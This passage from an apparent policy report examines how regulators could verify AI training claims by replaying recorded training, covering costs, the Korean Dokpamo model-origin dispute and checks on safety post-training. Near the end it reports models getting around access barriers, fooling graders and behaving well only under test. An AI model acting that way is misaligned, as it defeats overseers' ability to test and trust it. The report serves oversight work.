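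Badash and colleagues, two of whom also developed the 2024 method, make the auditor's computer imitate the developer's chip instead. NVIDIA doesn't publish exactly how its matrix units round, so they worked it out with specially built inputs. For example, they entered two large numbers that cancel and a tiny third one, then observed how small the third could be before it vanished from the total, which showed how many bits the unit keeps. Similar tests showed the order of the additions and that the unit cuts off surplus digits instead of rounding to the nearest value. A program built on these findings matched the chips bit for bit in 100,000 random multiplications of 16 × 16 matrices. The developer doesn't have to change anything, and the auditor only has to know which chip the developer used.

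Khattak and Mikaitis independently reached the same kind of result. In *Accurate Models of NVIDIA Tensor Cores* (2025), they refined software models of NVIDIA's matrix units until the models matched the real chips on 10 million random inputs. *Accurate Models of AMD Matrix Cores* (2026) extends that software to AMD. Auditors will therefore probably be able to imitate most chips that matter.

The program by Badash and colleagues is slow. On an Apple laptop processor, it takes 41 to 53 seconds to multiply two 4,096 × 4,096 matrices, which a modern AI chip does in less than a thousandth of a second. At that speed, replaying one ten-thousandth of a run of 10^25 FLOP would take about 11,000 years. It also covers only matrix multiplication. Attention and other operations need more reverse engineering, and nobody has yet built the method into a complete model. For now, the program could at most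 settle a dispute over a single operation, like those isolated by the procedure of Arun and colleagues. A version that runs on graphics processors might change this, but Badash and colleagues leave it to future work.

### The cost for a run of 10^25 FLOP

A run of 10^25 FLOP is more than 2,000 times the size of Open-1B. If each chip achieves 4 × 10^14 FLOP per second, training takes

10^25 / (4 × 10^14) = 2.5 × 10^10 chip-seconds ≈ 6.9 million chip-hours

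A training run of about 6.9 million chip-hours costs about $17 million at an assumed price of $2.50 per chip-hour. If the run is split into 10,000 segments, replaying one takes about 694 chip-hours and costs about $1,700. If 5% of the segments are falsely recorded, a regulator has to replay 59 chosen at random for a 95% chance of including at least one false segment. That takes about 41,000 chip-hours and costs about $100,000.

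Making the run repeatable can cost far more than replaying it. If the entire run is five times slower, the developer pays for another 28 million chip-hours, or about $70 million. The regulator's replay is also slower if it uses the same chips and software. The table applies the measured slowdowns to this run, on the assumption that they would stay the same on a large cluster, which nobody has tested.

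| Approach | Extra training cost | Cost of replaying 59 segments | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tolerance | None | $102,000 | False records can hide in the noise |
| Same chips and deterministic software, 2% slower | $0.35 million | $104,000 | Needs the same chips in the same arrangement |
| Exact 4-bit sums, 11.8–60.5% slower | $2–10.5 million | $115,000–164,000 | Tested on four chips at most |
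| Fixed order on all machines, 5 times slower | $69 million | $510,000 | Slows the whole run, checked or not |

A developer with 10,000 chips could finish this run in 29 days at full speed. At a fifth of that speed, the run would take almost five months unless the developer used five times as many chips. In a fast-moving market, that delay may harm the developer more than the added expense.

A regulator can't buy a cluster of 10,000 chips to match the developer's, but it could use the developer's own cluster for the replay. The 41,000 chip-hours of work would take only about four hours there. The regulator would have to make sure that the cluster was really doing the replay.

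### Storing the checkpoints

For each weight, an Open-1B checkpoint stores 2 bytes for the weight and 8 bytes for the optimizer's two running averages together. Each checkpoint takes up about 16 gigabytes, and the run's roughly 810 checkpoints take up about 13 terabytes.

A run of 10^25 FLOP might produce a model with 300 billion weights. Each checkpoint would take up 3 terabytes, so 10,000 of them would take up 30 petabytes. At an assumed $20 per terabyte per month, storing them would cost $600,000 a month, or $7.2 million a year, which is about 70 times the cost of the replay.

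Saving only 1,000 checkpoints would cut the storage bill to $720,000 a year. The 59 segments would then make up 5.9% of the run instead of 0.59%, and replaying them would cost about $1 million. The total for a year would fall from $7.3 million to $1.7 million. The longer segments would weaken detection only if the regulator allowed a tolerance instead of requiring the bits to match exactly. At a 2% slowdown, deterministic training could therefore save more in storage than it costs in computing. The developer could also delete most of the checkpoints, keep their hashes, and recompute a missing file when the regulator asks for it. That works only if the run repeats exactly, because otherwise the recomputed file would not match its hash.

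### Who bears which cost

The developer bears the large costs, which are slower training and storage. It pays them on every run the rule covers, even if the regulator never replays a segment. Replay costs about $100,000 to $1 million, which is small next to the training bill, and only arises in an audit. The regulator pays for it unless the law passes the cost on to the developer.

This division gives a regulator an incentive to ask for too much. If the regulator required identical bits on every machine, it could use any hardware and set the tolerance to zero, but the method used for Open-1B would raise the developer's computing bill from $17 million to about $87 million. Deterministic training on the developer's usual chips allows the same exact comparison for perhaps $0.35 million, provided the regulator can get access to those chips. On present evidence, that is the more reasonable demand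 for a large run.

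## Checking where a model came from

In January 2026 South Korea's Ministry of Science and ICT had to decide whether the companies in a national AI competition had trained their models from scratch. Public computing support depended on the answer. The ministry relied on experts who read the companies' training records, so the case gives some idea of what a regulator can establish without re-running any training.

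### The Korean programme and its rule

The competition, known as Dokpamo, began in 2025 with five teams. It is meant to give the country AI models that don't depend on foreign ones. The ministry supports the teams with data and leased graphics processors. Digital Today, a Korean technology news site, reports that the ministry's guidance defined an eligible model as a domestic one whose developer carries out everything from design to pre-training, the main training run on general data. A fine-tuned version of an overseas model did not qualify, however well it performed.

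In the first evaluation, the ministry tested originality on technical, policy and ethical grounds, according to The Korea Times' *Naver Cloud, NC AI cut from national AI foundation model race*. The technical test required the developer to train the whole model from scratch with its own architecture, data and learning process, though it could use open-source tools. The policy and ethical tests required that no outside licence restrict control of the model, and that the developer be open about its use of open-source material and follow the licences.

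### The accusation against Upstage

On January 1, two weeks before the ministry announced its results, the head of the start-up Sionic AI, Seok-hyun Ko, published an accusation against one of the five teams. Ko argued that Solar Open 100B, a model by the Korean company Upstage, derived from GLM-4.5-Air, a model by the Chinese company Zhipu AI. The evidence was a similarity of 0.99 between the two models' LayerNorm weights. LayerNorm is an operation that keeps the numbers passing through a network within a steady range, and its weights are multipliers, one for each number. Ko used cosine similarity, which for two lists of weights a and b is

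cos(a, b) = Σ a_i b_i / (‖a‖ · ‖b‖)

Cosine similarity is 1 if the lists are proportional to each other and about 0 if they are unrelated and centred on zero. LayerNorm weights are not centred on zero, however, because most of them stay positive throughout training. Two unrelated lists with the same mean m and standard deviation s have a cosine similarity of about m² / (m² + s²). If the mean is 0.5 and the standard deviation is 0.05, that comes to 0.25 / 0.2525, or 0.99. Unrelated models can therefore have a score that looks like proof of copying. Sionic AI accepted this point in a second analysis, *Solar-GLM Derivation Analysis Revisited*, and concluded that a score of 0.99 is meaningful only when compared with the scores of other pairs of models.

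Upstage's chief executive, Sung Hoon Kim, responded on January 2 at a meeting with people from industry and government that was also streamed online. Digital Today reports that he raised the same objection to cosine similarity and also pointed to the tokenizer, the fixed vocabulary of word pieces in which a model reads text. Solar Open's vocabulary has about 196,000 entries and the other model's has about 150,000. They share about 80,000, or 41% of Solar Open's, while Kim said that tokenizers of the same family usually overlap by more than 70%. The low overlap is decent evidence that Upstage built its own tokenizer, but a developer can fit a new tokenizer to borrowed weights.

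Kim also pointed out that the LayerNorm weights in question make up only about 0.0004% of the model, which is a fair criticism of the accusation. But Kim's claim that the other 99.9996% was completely different doesn't follow, since Ko's comparison did not cover those weights.

More importantly, Kim showed training logs and checkpoints at the meeting. A training log records measurements such as the loss and speed at each step. An informed viewer could look for several signs of a random start, including a high initial loss. A model that gives equal probability to each of 196,608 word pieces has a loss of ln 196,608, or about 12.2, and a newly initialised model begins close to that level. A model that began with another model's trained weights would normally start much lower or, if it needed a new vocabulary, improve much faster.

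Kim also had only a day to prepare, which counts in Upstage's favour because inventing a believable training history for a model with 100 billion weights in that time would have been very hard. But short notice offers no protection against a developer that plans a deception before training starts.

### What the ministry's experts examined

The ministry's panel had ten outside specialists from industry, universities and research institutes. They reviewed the teams' technical reports and training logs to assess how each team developed its model, how capable the team was and how original the work was. Press accounts of the panel and of Upstage's meeting describe people inspecting records, not re-running training.

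On January 15 the ministry announced that Upstage, LG AI Research and SK Telecom would advance. It excluded Naver Cloud for failing the originality requirement, although Naver had passed the benchmark tests. Naver's model used video and audio encoders from Qwen, a family of open models from the Chinese company Alibaba. An encoder is a component that turns images or sound into numbers the language model can process. Naver had kept the encoders frozen, meaning its own training did not change their weights.

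*Fate Determined by Originality Criteria* (The Asia Business Daily, 2026) reports that vice minister Ryu Je-myung said Naver's own technical report mentioned the encoders. Naver argued that it had its own encoder and that the borrowed ones were a minor part of the project. The ministry did not consider this argument because it arrived after the evaluation had begun. The only exclusion over origin was therefore a dispute about what the rule allowed, and it required no forensic work because the facts were already public.

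### The second round

Ryu promised more detailed guidelines on training from scratch for the second round, possibly with graded scores, but the teams began work without them. Digital Today quoted an official at one participating company as saying that the missing criteria made it hard to set a direction for development. The companies were especially unsure how much open-source material they could use.

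Motif Technologies joined the three remaining teams, and the ministry announced the results on August 18. The evaluation gave 40 points for benchmarks, 35 for expert assessment and 25 for user assessment. Money Today's *Government, after controversy over 'blind evaluation' of Independent AI Foundation Models* reports that the ten experts again checked minimum standards of independence on technical, policy and ethical grounds. SK Telecom received 70.6 points, Upstage 69.9, LG AI Research 69.0 and Motif 65.8. Motif had the best result on the international benchmark but was eliminated, for reasons unrelated to its model's origin. Lee (2026), in *LG AI Research, SK Telecom, Upstage survive next cut*, reports that Ryu attributed the elimination to lower marks for usability.

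The second round brought a different dispute about training. AfterQuery, an American data company, announced that it had been the only data partner for Motif's model, and competitors suspected that Motif had trained the model to score well on the benchmark. The ministry consulted Artificial Analysis, which runs the benchmark and found no sign of systematic memorization. Industry critics replied that Artificial Analysis sees only a model's answers, which cannot show what data or methods went into the model (서, 2026, *과기정통부, '벤치맥싱' 논란에 독파모 3차 평가 보완 검토*). Motif said that the collaboration was meant to improve the model's performance as an agent, not just its scores. With a training transcript, the experts could have read the disputed data.

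The expert assessment was also hard for outsiders to follow. *이의 제기에 공개된 독파모 점수* (장, 김 and 이, 2026) reports one participant's complaint that the ministry had published only total scores for it, without explaining how it chose the experts or what they marked. If the panel's judgement on origin rests on the same kind of reading, another panel repeating it could not be sure of reaching the same result.

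### Similarity, logs and replay

Weight similarity is the easiest evidence of origin to obtain, because anyone can compute it when both models are public. It can prove copying, since chance can't plausibly explain a close match between billions of weights in two models. It would have established where Naver's encoders came from even if the technical report had left this out, because frozen weights are identical to those in the public file and comparing hashes would reveal the match.

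Comparing weights cannot prove that a model was trained from scratch, because long further training moves the weights away from where they started. In Upstage's case, comparing all the corresponding weights of the two models, with unrelated models as a baseline, could have ruled out light fine-tuning of GLM-4.5-Air, but not months of training that started from its weights. The test by Kuditipudi and colleagues, which looks for traces of the original model's data order, is more reliable than this comparison after further training. But it requires knowing that order, and in this dispute probably only Zhipu AI did.

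A regulator can use logs to check whether a developer's account is consistent, and can compare them with outside records. For example, the *Solar Open Technical Report* (2026) states that Upstage trained the model on 19.7 trillion tokens with 60 servers of NVIDIA B200 chips, and eventually reached 7,200 tokens per second. That must be the speed of one chip, because the whole cluster would have taken 87 years at that speed. With eight chips per server, the run would have taken at least 66 days. Whoever leased out the chips could confirm whether Upstage had them for that long.

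A developer writes its own training log, so checkpoints are better evidence. An examiner can load one and measure whether its loss matches the log. But genuine checkpoints don't prove that each one was trained from the one before. Replaying the training between them tests this. In the Upstage dispute, replay could have settled whether the recorded training led from a random start to the released model, provided that Upstage had kept a full transcript and trained in a way that others could repeat.

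### A provenance replay, step by step

To check a claim that a model started from random weights, a regulator would have to adapt the general procedure for sampled replay, because a developer needs only one false segment to bring in another model's weights. A check could run like this:

1. The regulator recomputes the data-dependent seed from the committed hashes. It then runs the initialisation code and compares the result with the first checkpoint.
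2. It replays all of the earliest segments.
3. It measures how far the weights moved in every later segment, then replays the segments with unusual jumps and a random sample of the rest.
4. It follows the chain of hashes from the first checkpoint to the last, and compares the last with the released weights.

The first step takes very little computing and rules out the simplest kind of false claim. A seed is far too short to contain another model's billions of trained weights, so starting weights generated from the seed contain no training from another model. The regulator still has to read the initialisation code to make sure it doesn't load weights from a file.

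The early segments deserve special attention because a developer that borrows weights saves the most on training by bringing them in near the beginning. Weights also change the most at this stage of honest training, which makes an artificial jump harder to notice. Replaying the early segments in full can expose borrowed weights even if no one notices a jump.

Later in the run, the random sample and the measurement of jumps can each detect changes that the other would miss. A random sample of 59 segments out of 1,000 would miss a single false one about 94% of the time. But weights from a separately trained model are normally far from the developer's own, so a switch within one segment should produce an obvious jump, as it did when Choi and colleagues spliced two runs together. If the developer spreads the change over 50 segments to make each movement look normal, the sample will include at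 least one of them about 95% of the time. This reasoning assumes that the two models' weights are far apart, and nobody has tested the two checks together on a large model.

The chain of hashes has to include every step after the main run, such as post-training and any conversion of the weights to a format with fewer bits. Developers sometimes return to an earlier checkpoint when training goes wrong. The record then branches, and the regulator follows the branch that leads to the release. For a model with public weights, such as Solar Open, anyone can compute the hash of the released file. If the company only offers the model as an online service, the regulator must also find a way to match the record to the model that users reach.

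The computing needed to check Solar Open would have been affordable. At 7,200 tokens per second, the whole run took at least 760,000 chip-hours. If Upstage had divided it into 1,000 segments, replaying the first ten and 59 later ones would have taken about 52,000 chip-hours, or $131,000 at the $2.50 per chip-hour assumed earlier.

The ministry is also in a better position than most regulators because it leases chips for the teams. It planned to provide about 1,000 B200 chips in the second half of 2026, which could finish the replay in a little over two days. Upstage used the same chip model, so deterministic software might be enough to make the results match exactly. The ministry plans to choose the final two teams between the end of 2026 and early 2027, according to The Asia Business Daily's *Motif Scores High on AAII Benchmark but Eliminated in Second Evaluation* (2026). The ministry could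 replay only runs for which the teams had already kept the necessary records.

### A frozen borrowed component

A borrowed encoder like Naver's would show up in the first step of the replay, because its weights cannot be regenerated from the seed. An honest developer would list the encoder as a separate input file, and the regulator could compare that file's hash with the hash of the public Qwen file. A developer that borrowed an encoder but claimed to have initialised its own would fail the check.

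The Korean officials explained the rule in slightly different ways. Jeong Haedong, a project manager at the public institute that plans Korean technology research, said the problem was that Naver used the encoder in a frozen state. Ryu said that a team using an open model had to clear the weights completely and retrain with its own data. An encoder that starts with Qwen's weights and then receives further training would pass Jeong's version and fail Ryu's. Replay could establish whether a developer froze the weights, trained them further or cleared them and retrained, but the ministry would still have to decide which version of the rule it meant.

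### A model built on the developer's own earlier model

Upstage's entry in the second round was Solar Open 2, a model with 250 billion weights. The *Solar Open 2 Technical Report* (2026) says the company transferred 5.69 billion weights from Solar Open 1, the model in the January dispute, and trained the rest through full pre-training. Interfaze's *Solar Open2 250B*, which describes the model for users, puts the transferred share at 2.3% and says the remaining weights started at random values.

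The weights that translate between word pieces and the network's internal numbers could be reused only because the two models have the same vocabulary. These weights form an input table and an output table. Each table has 4,096 numbers for each of the 196,608 word pieces, so together they account for about 1.6 billion of the transferred weights.

Upstage advanced to the third round with this model, so the panel evidently did not regard the transfer as a breach of the minimum standard. That decision is consistent with a rule against dependence on foreign models. But the earlier dispute still matters, because if Solar Open 1 had contained training borrowed from another model, some of it would have carried over to Solar Open 2.

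A provenance replay of Solar Open 2 would therefore need two sources for the starting weights. The regulator would generate the random part from the seed, take the transferred part from the last checkpoint of Solar Open 1, and re-run the code that combined them. It would then have to check Solar Open 1's training records back to that model's own random start. If Upstage hadn't kept those records, the regulator could confirm how the company made Solar Open 2 from its starting weights, but not where 2.3% of those weights originally came from.

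Developers often reuse their own models, so they should have to keep a model's training transcript for as long as any descendant of that model is in use, even after the original is retired. To reduce the burden, a regulator could check each model once and record the hash of its final weights. It would then not need to recheck that model when later models start from the same file.

### Training on another model's outputs

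A developer can also acquire another model's abilities without using its weights, by training on text that model wrote. This is a form of distillation, in which a "student" model learns from a "teacher". The student can start from random weights, every segment can match the record, and the chain of hashes can be complete. The teacher's text is part of the training data, and the regulator can't tell from a document's hash who or what wrote it.

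Some kinds of distillation leave more evidence in the training record. The teacher may supply a probability for every possible next word piece, or score the student's answers during training. To repeat that step, the regulator needs either the teacher's weights or a stored copy of its outputs, so the record at least shows that a teacher was involved. Upstage used this kind of method for Solar Open 2. It trained twelve specialist models, then combined their skills in a single model by using them as its teachers. A full provenance check would also have to cover where the twelve specialists came from.

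If the teacher model only supplied text, the regulator has to look for evidence outside the computation, such as contracts with data suppliers or bills for using another company's model. The transcript identifies exactly which documents need an explanation. This limit on what re-running can show matters for the Korean programme because the ministry's technical test requires self-developed data as well as newly initialised weights. A developer could fully meet the weights requirement while relying on a foreign model for much of what its own model learned.

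### Is origin the right thing to check?

Digital Today reports that Kyung-jeon Lee, a professor at Kyung Hee University, criticised Naver's exclusion, arguing that the important issue is a country's rights over a model. In this view, a country that can modify and operate a model independently need not insist that a domestic company trained every part. Other critics pointed out that the programme aims for 95% of the performance of leading global models, and said that limited use of foreign components makes sense if the licences allow it.

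The ministry answered that developers commonly use open source, but that initialising the weights and then training them is a basic condition for an independent model. It said that industry and academia broadly accept this condition in Korea and abroad. Its policy test already required developers to have control of the model without restrictions from outside licences, so it treated control as necessary but not sufficient. Seong-yeop Lee, a professor at Korea University, supported the decision because a model for core national infrastructure must not carry a risk of technological dependence, and also thought the government should define independence as concretely as possible.

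Kyung-jeon Lee's objection is convincing if the aim is only to keep using and adapting a model that the country already has. The ministry acknowledged that Naver's borrowed encoders carried no licence restrictions. Its rule makes more sense if the country also wants companies that can build the next model when no foreign developer releases suitable weights. A regulator that cares only about control can mostly rely on reading licences and testing whether the developer can run and retrain the model. Replay is worth doing only if the law treats models differently depending on where they came from.

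## Checking that claimed safety training took place

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the report on testing and safeguards released with the model in September 2026, states that "new U18 safety was integrated into post-training". This training for users under 18 (U18) is meant to make the model apply stricter limits on subjects such as eating disorders, self-harm and sexual content when the user is probably a teenager.

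Nobody could check that sentence as it stands, because a few minutes of training on a hundred conversations would make it literally true. A regulator would first have to ask OpenAI which data it used, at which stage and for how many steps. The claim then has five parts:

1. The safety data existed.
2. OpenAI ran the stated training procedure on it.
3. That training produced these particular weights.
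4. These weights are the ones that answer users.
5. The training made the model safer.

Replay can confirm that the procedure ran on the data and produced these weights. The regulator compares hashes and reads a sample to establish that the data existed, and the sample also shows whether the examples relate to teenagers. The regulator needs to check the running service separately to find out which weights it uses to answer users, and only behavioural tests can show whether the model became safer. *Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* (Reuel, Bucknall and colleagues, 2025) also treats verifying training data, a model's properties and systems that keep changing as separate unsolved problems.

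OpenAI reports that Astra did better than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, in all six categories of its tests for teenage users. But the two models differ in many ways, so the scores don't show how much the new training contributed. With a training transcript, the regulator could measure this more cleanly by giving the same tests to the checkpoints from before and after the safety stage. If the developer mixed the safety data with other data, as the word "integrated" suggests, the regulator could replay the stage without the safety data and test both versions.

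### How much of post-training can the regulator replay?

Random sampling is a poor way to check claims about safety training. Safety data may be only a small part of post-training, and a small sample will probably miss a single false segment. Replaying all of post-training avoids this problem and is affordable for many models.

The Italian model EngGPT2, which has 16 billion weights, is an example. *EngGPT2* (2026) gives about 235,000 chip-hours for the main training run and about 4,000 for post-training. The share of post-training in the two together is

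4,000 / (235,000 + 4,000) ≈ 1.7%

At the $2.50 per chip-hour assumed earlier, replaying all of it would cost about $10,000.

Developers often run a post-training stage several times to find good settings, but the regulator only has to replay the run that led to the release. *Olmo 3* (2025) describes four fine-tuning runs of an open model with 32 billion weights, each using a different learning rate and taking 36 hours on 256 chips. Replaying one run would take about 9,200 chip-hours, compared with about 37,000 for all four.

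Post-training isn't always short, though. *A Sovereign, Indic-First, Reasoning Model* (2026) records about 35,000 chip-hours of further pre-training of an existing model, about 17,200 of fine-tuning on examples and 763 of reinforcement learning. Post-training, almost all of it fine-tuning, therefore took about a third of the recorded chip-hours. The reinforcement learning took only 40 steps, and a regulator could replay all of it for about $1,900.

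Large developers now spend much more on reinforcement learning. The Chinese company Xiaomi spent $2.6 million on it for MiMo-V2.6-Pro, according to *MiMo-V2.6* (2026). The company gives no price for the main run, but the published figures allow an estimate. The model has about a trillion weights, of which 42 billion are active for any one token, and it trained on 30 trillion tokens. By the usual rule of thumb, training takes six operations per active weight and token:

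6 × 42 billion × 30 trillion ≈ 7.6 × 10^24 FLOP

That would cost about $13 million at the chip speed and price used earlier for a run of 10^25 FLOP. Reinforcement learning would then make up about a sixth of the total, ten times the share that all post-training made up in EngGPT2.

Post-training's share of compute may keep growing. In experiments with small models, *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* (2026) found that the best share of compute for reinforcement learning rose from about 20% for a model with 50 million weights to about 28% for one with 680 million. That trend can't be extended to a trillion weights with much confidence, but it would be unwise for a rule to assume that post-training will always take little compute to replay in full.

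### Why reinforcement learning is harder

In each step of reinforcement learning, the model generates answers to a batch of prompts, a grader scores them, and the training software updates the weights. In Xiaomi's run, one step used 1,568 prompts with 16 answers each, for a total of about 25,000 answers and up to 3.7 billion tokens.

The data-dependent seed can't protect this stage, because the answers don't exist until the model produces them. The developer can commit in advance only to the prompts, the settings and the grader.

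Once the answers and scores are on file, however, the update itself is an ordinary training step. Leaving out a term that drops some tokens, the loss that Xiaomi's software minimises for a group of answers is

L = −(1/N) Σ_i Σ_t r_{i,t} A_i log π(o_{i,t})

Here o_{i,t} is token t of answer i, π(o_{i,t}) is its probability under the current weights, and N is the number of tokens in the group. A_i, the advantage, measures how much better answer i scored than the others. Slightly older weights may have generated the answer, and the ratio r_{i,t} corrects for this.

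Suppose, for example, that the model gives four answers to a dangerous request, one of which is a refusal. The safety grader scores the refusal 1 and the other three 0. In the simplest version, the advantage is the score minus the group's average of 0.25, so the refusal gets 0.75 and the others get −0.25 each. The update makes refusing more likely. If the developer had really rewarded the three compliant answers and changed the scores on file afterwards, every advantage in the real training would have had the opposite sign, and a replay using the altered scores would move the weights in the opposite direction from the original update.

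The regulator can therefore replay the updates without generating anything. Generation took 43.8% of Xiaomi's spending on reinforcement learning, grading 12.7% and the updates 43.5%. Replaying every update would cost about $1.1 million, and replaying a random tenth of them about $110,000.

The remaining question is whether the answers on file came from the model. Two features of current practice make them hard to regenerate exactly.

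First, generation and training usually run on different software. Zhong, Ling and colleagues (2026) explain in *Diagnosing Training Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning* that the two programs can assign different probabilities to the same text, even though these should match exactly. Rounding is again the cause, because each program adds numbers in the order that suits its task.

Second, answer generation and training are often not synchronized. Xiaomi's system trains on finished answers while others are still in progress. When a batch is full, it interrupts the unfinished answers and resumes them after the weights have changed. A single long answer can therefore come from several versions of the model. To regenerate it, a regulator would need each of those versions and the exact points in the answer where the model changed.

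### What the developer can record

The regulator can also check a recorded answer by running it through the saved weights and reading off the probability of each token. This is much faster than regenerating the answer, because the model can process all the tokens at once. Text from another source would contain many tokens that the model was unlikely to choose. The developer can also commit to each completed batch immediately, so that it can't rewrite the batch later to suit the audit.

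| Record | Earliest commitment | Check |
|---|---|---|
| Prompts, settings and grading instructions | Before training | Compare hashes and read a sample |
| Answers, with the version of the weights behind each part | After each batch | Compute token probabilities from the saved weights |
| Results from tools, such as web pages or program output | After each batch | Run the tool again if its environment is frozen; otherwise read the log |
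| Scores | After each batch | Run the grader again |
| Updated weights | At each checkpoint | Replay the update |

Developers already keep much of this data for their own purposes. The software described in Together AI's *Inference* exports the probability of every generated token. It also exports the routing (which parts of the network process each token) so that training can repeat it. Xiaomi records the routing too, along with the set of likely tokens from which the model drew each token, so a recorded token outside that set would be suspicious.

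*Avalon-M1* (2026) describes audits every one to three days, each covering 10,000 to 100,000 sessions in 147 training environments. The developer extracts every tool result, score and error from the training logs and looks for signs that the model cheated, such as attempts to read the grader's files. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical guide, advises developers to log every answer with each component of its score so that they can answer new questions about old runs. A regulator would ask for a similar log, but would also require developers to include hashes and retain the log.

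The text from one of Xiaomi's largest training steps would take up about 30 gigabytes, at 8 bytes per token for its identity and probability. Recording the routing would take about 4 terabytes per step, at 2 bytes per choice. A full checkpoint would take about 10 terabytes if Xiaomi stored 10 bytes per weight, as Gensyn did for Open-1B. Deleting most checkpoints and recomputing them on request would again save the most space, provided the recomputed updates exactly match the originals.

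Without a transcript, the regulator has a much weaker option. *Auditing Data Membership in Reinforcement Learning With Verifiable Rewards* (2025) tests whether particular prompts were part of reinforcement learning by comparing the released weights with the model they started from. Prompts that the original model already handled well leave only a faint trace. This seriously limits the test's use for safety training, because a developer may include many requests that the model already refuses.

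### Recent work on repeatable reinforcement learning

Since 2025, several teams have made the generation step repeatable. An ordinary service processes many requests together, and the number of requests in a batch affects how the chip groups its additions, which can change the answer to a prompt. *Reproducibility is the New Copyleft* (2026) reports that Thinking Machines Lab, an AI company, removed this dependence and got identical bits in 1,000 repeated runs of a model with 8 billion weights. The change reduced the output per chip by about 61.5%, and the team behind the SGLang software later cut the loss to about 34%. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) then reported that two independent reinforcement learning runs on a model of that size produced identical curves.

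Others have made the generation and training programs produce matching results. vLLM's *No More Train-Inference Mismatch* reports a bit-for-bit match for a model with 1.7 billion weights. *Deterministic Inference across Tensor Parallel Sizes That Eliminates Training-Inference Mismatch* (2025) extends this to cases where the two programs split the model across different numbers of chips, which would help a regulator that has fewer chips than the developer.

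The largest of these tests, reported in *IsoExec* (Jiang, 2026), used a model with 35 billion weights. Jiang fixed every setting that affects rounding, and each step took 25% longer over a run of 50 steps. The software computes a hash of these settings and checks that generation and training use the same ones. A developer could give that hash to the regulator with its other commitments. Developers also have their own reason to want generation and training to match. Jiang cites a run by the company Fireworks in which a mismatch between the two led the software to discard about 45% of tokens, and the model's scores collapsed around step 20.

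Training runs for agents that use tools are still hard to repeat exactly. *Full Determinism for Reproducible RL Training*, by Hu, Huang and colleagues, documents a setting in the training software verl that makes two runs identical when each answer is a single reply. It typically cuts throughput by 10–30%, and by more if a second model does the grading. The setting doesn't work for tasks with several rounds of tool use, because tools take a different amount of time on each run, which changes the order in which requests arrive. The paper recommends the setting for debugging and research but advises against using it in production. On this evidence, a regulator should require developers to log the answers and tool results and to make the training updates repeatable. It should not require an entire agent run to be repeatable, because standard software can't yet do that.

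### From the record to the model that users reach

Even a perfect training record is of little use if the company serves a different model. The simplest check is for the regulator to hash the weights on the company's servers and compare the result with the hash of the last file in the record. If the company converted the weights to fewer bits for serving, the regulator also repeats that conversion, which took only 8 chip-hours for the Indian-language model above.

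A hash taken on one server doesn't prove that other servers use the same file. The regulator can also send prompts through ordinary accounts, keep the answers, and later ask the company for the settings and random seeds behind them. It then recomputes the answers from the audited weights. Exact agreement requires repeatable generation, which would reduce a company's capacity by a third, and few companies would accept that. Checking that token probabilities match within a tolerance places almost no burden on the company, though it might miss a small change to the weights. Since the regulator wrote the prompts, the check doesn't expose anyone's private conversations.

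Models with identical weights can behave differently in service. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 describes them as two configurations of one model, with Fable having additional safeguards that stop it from performing certain tasks in biology and cybersecurity. A regulator that checked only the weights could not tell the two apart. Similarly, OpenAI's model can apply its stricter limits for teenagers only if the service correctly identifies the user as a likely teenager, so the regulator would need to include test accounts registered to teenagers.

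The result of a check also stops applying when the model changes. Models evidently do change after launch, since OpenAI warns that the scores it shows for older models may come from later versions than those it first released. *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency* (2025) reports that further fine-tuning can make a model less safe. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes that audit findings should state the conditions under which they hold and lapse automatically when those conditions change. For replay, the natural condition is that the hash of the model's weights stays the same. If the weights change, the regulator only has to replay the new training, starting from the checkpoint it has already checked, whereas it would have to repeat the behavioural tests in full.

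### When a false statement is a violation

The clearest current rule is California's SB 53, whose main duties are now in *Business and Professions Code section 22757.12*. Frontier developers must not make materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk from their models or about how they manage that risk. Large frontier developers must also not misstate how they implement, or comply with, their published safety frameworks. Wharton's *Developments in Accountable AI* explains that the law applies to models trained with more than 10^26 FLOP, including fine-tuning and later modifications, and that "large" developers are those above a revenue threshold.

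The ban is narrow because of how the law defines catastrophic risk. AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), an entry in a database of AI laws, gives the definition as a material contribution to death or serious injury for more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. The incident must involve expert-level help with weapons such as biological ones, certain serious crimes committed by a model without meaningful human oversight, or a model evading control. A false statement about training for eating disorders would probably fall outside this definition, but it could still violate the law if the developer had promised that training in its framework. OpenAI's statements about training Astra to resist attempts to extract dangerous biological information are much closer to what the definition covers.

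The law also exempts a developer's good-faith statements if they were reasonable under the circumstances. A developer could invoke this exemption if its safety training worked less well than it expected. The exemption would be harder to invoke for a false claim that training took place, since the developer controls its own logs. The parts of a safety claim that replay can check are therefore easier to enforce than a broad promise that the model is safe.

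SB 53 does less to preserve the evidence. A developer that redacts a published document must keep the unredacted information for five years, but that provision doesn't require it to keep a training transcript. *What SB 53, California's new AI law, does* notes that employees can report violations to the Attorney General, who enforces the law. Someone who worked on the training could tell a regulator which stage to replay, if the records still exist.

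Broader rules cover some of what SB 53 leaves out. The US Federal Trade Commission Act prohibits deceptive commercial practices, which can include false claims to consumers about a product's safety. The EU's AI Act lets the European Commission fine the provider of a general-purpose model for giving incorrect or misleading answers to its requests for information. A developer that repeated a false training claim in such an answer would risk a fine even if the original claim had appeared only in a system card.

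### Does auditing the procedure reward form over effect?

A developer could give its model ineffective safety training, record every step and pass the replay. It might prefer this to better training that is harder to document. Brundage and colleagues warn that auditing could become a checkbox exercise. The effect of safety training varies widely. OpenAI trained both GPT-5.6 Sol and Astra to follow its safety policies, yet in one of its tests Sol tried to get around a warning or access barrier in 64% of attempts and Astra in 19%. A run in which the model learned to fool the grader would also pass the replay, because the recorded scores did produce the recorded weights.

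Replay can show that a developer never did the safety work it claimed, which behavioural tests are poor at finding. A model may pass those tests without that work because an earlier stage of training had already made it cautious, or because it behaves well only when it appears to be under test. Choi and colleagues add that an auditor who knows what went into a model can target its examination better.

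Behavioural tests also depend on claims about training. OpenAI says that half the prompts in its tests of resistance to manipulation came from an automated attacker that it had not used to generate training data. It also says that it built some of its other tests only after Astra's training had finished, and that it did not create training environments to match a test in which the model could cheat by attacking planted targets. These statements make the good scores persuasive, and a regulator with a complete transcript could check them by searching the prompts and environments and comparing dates.

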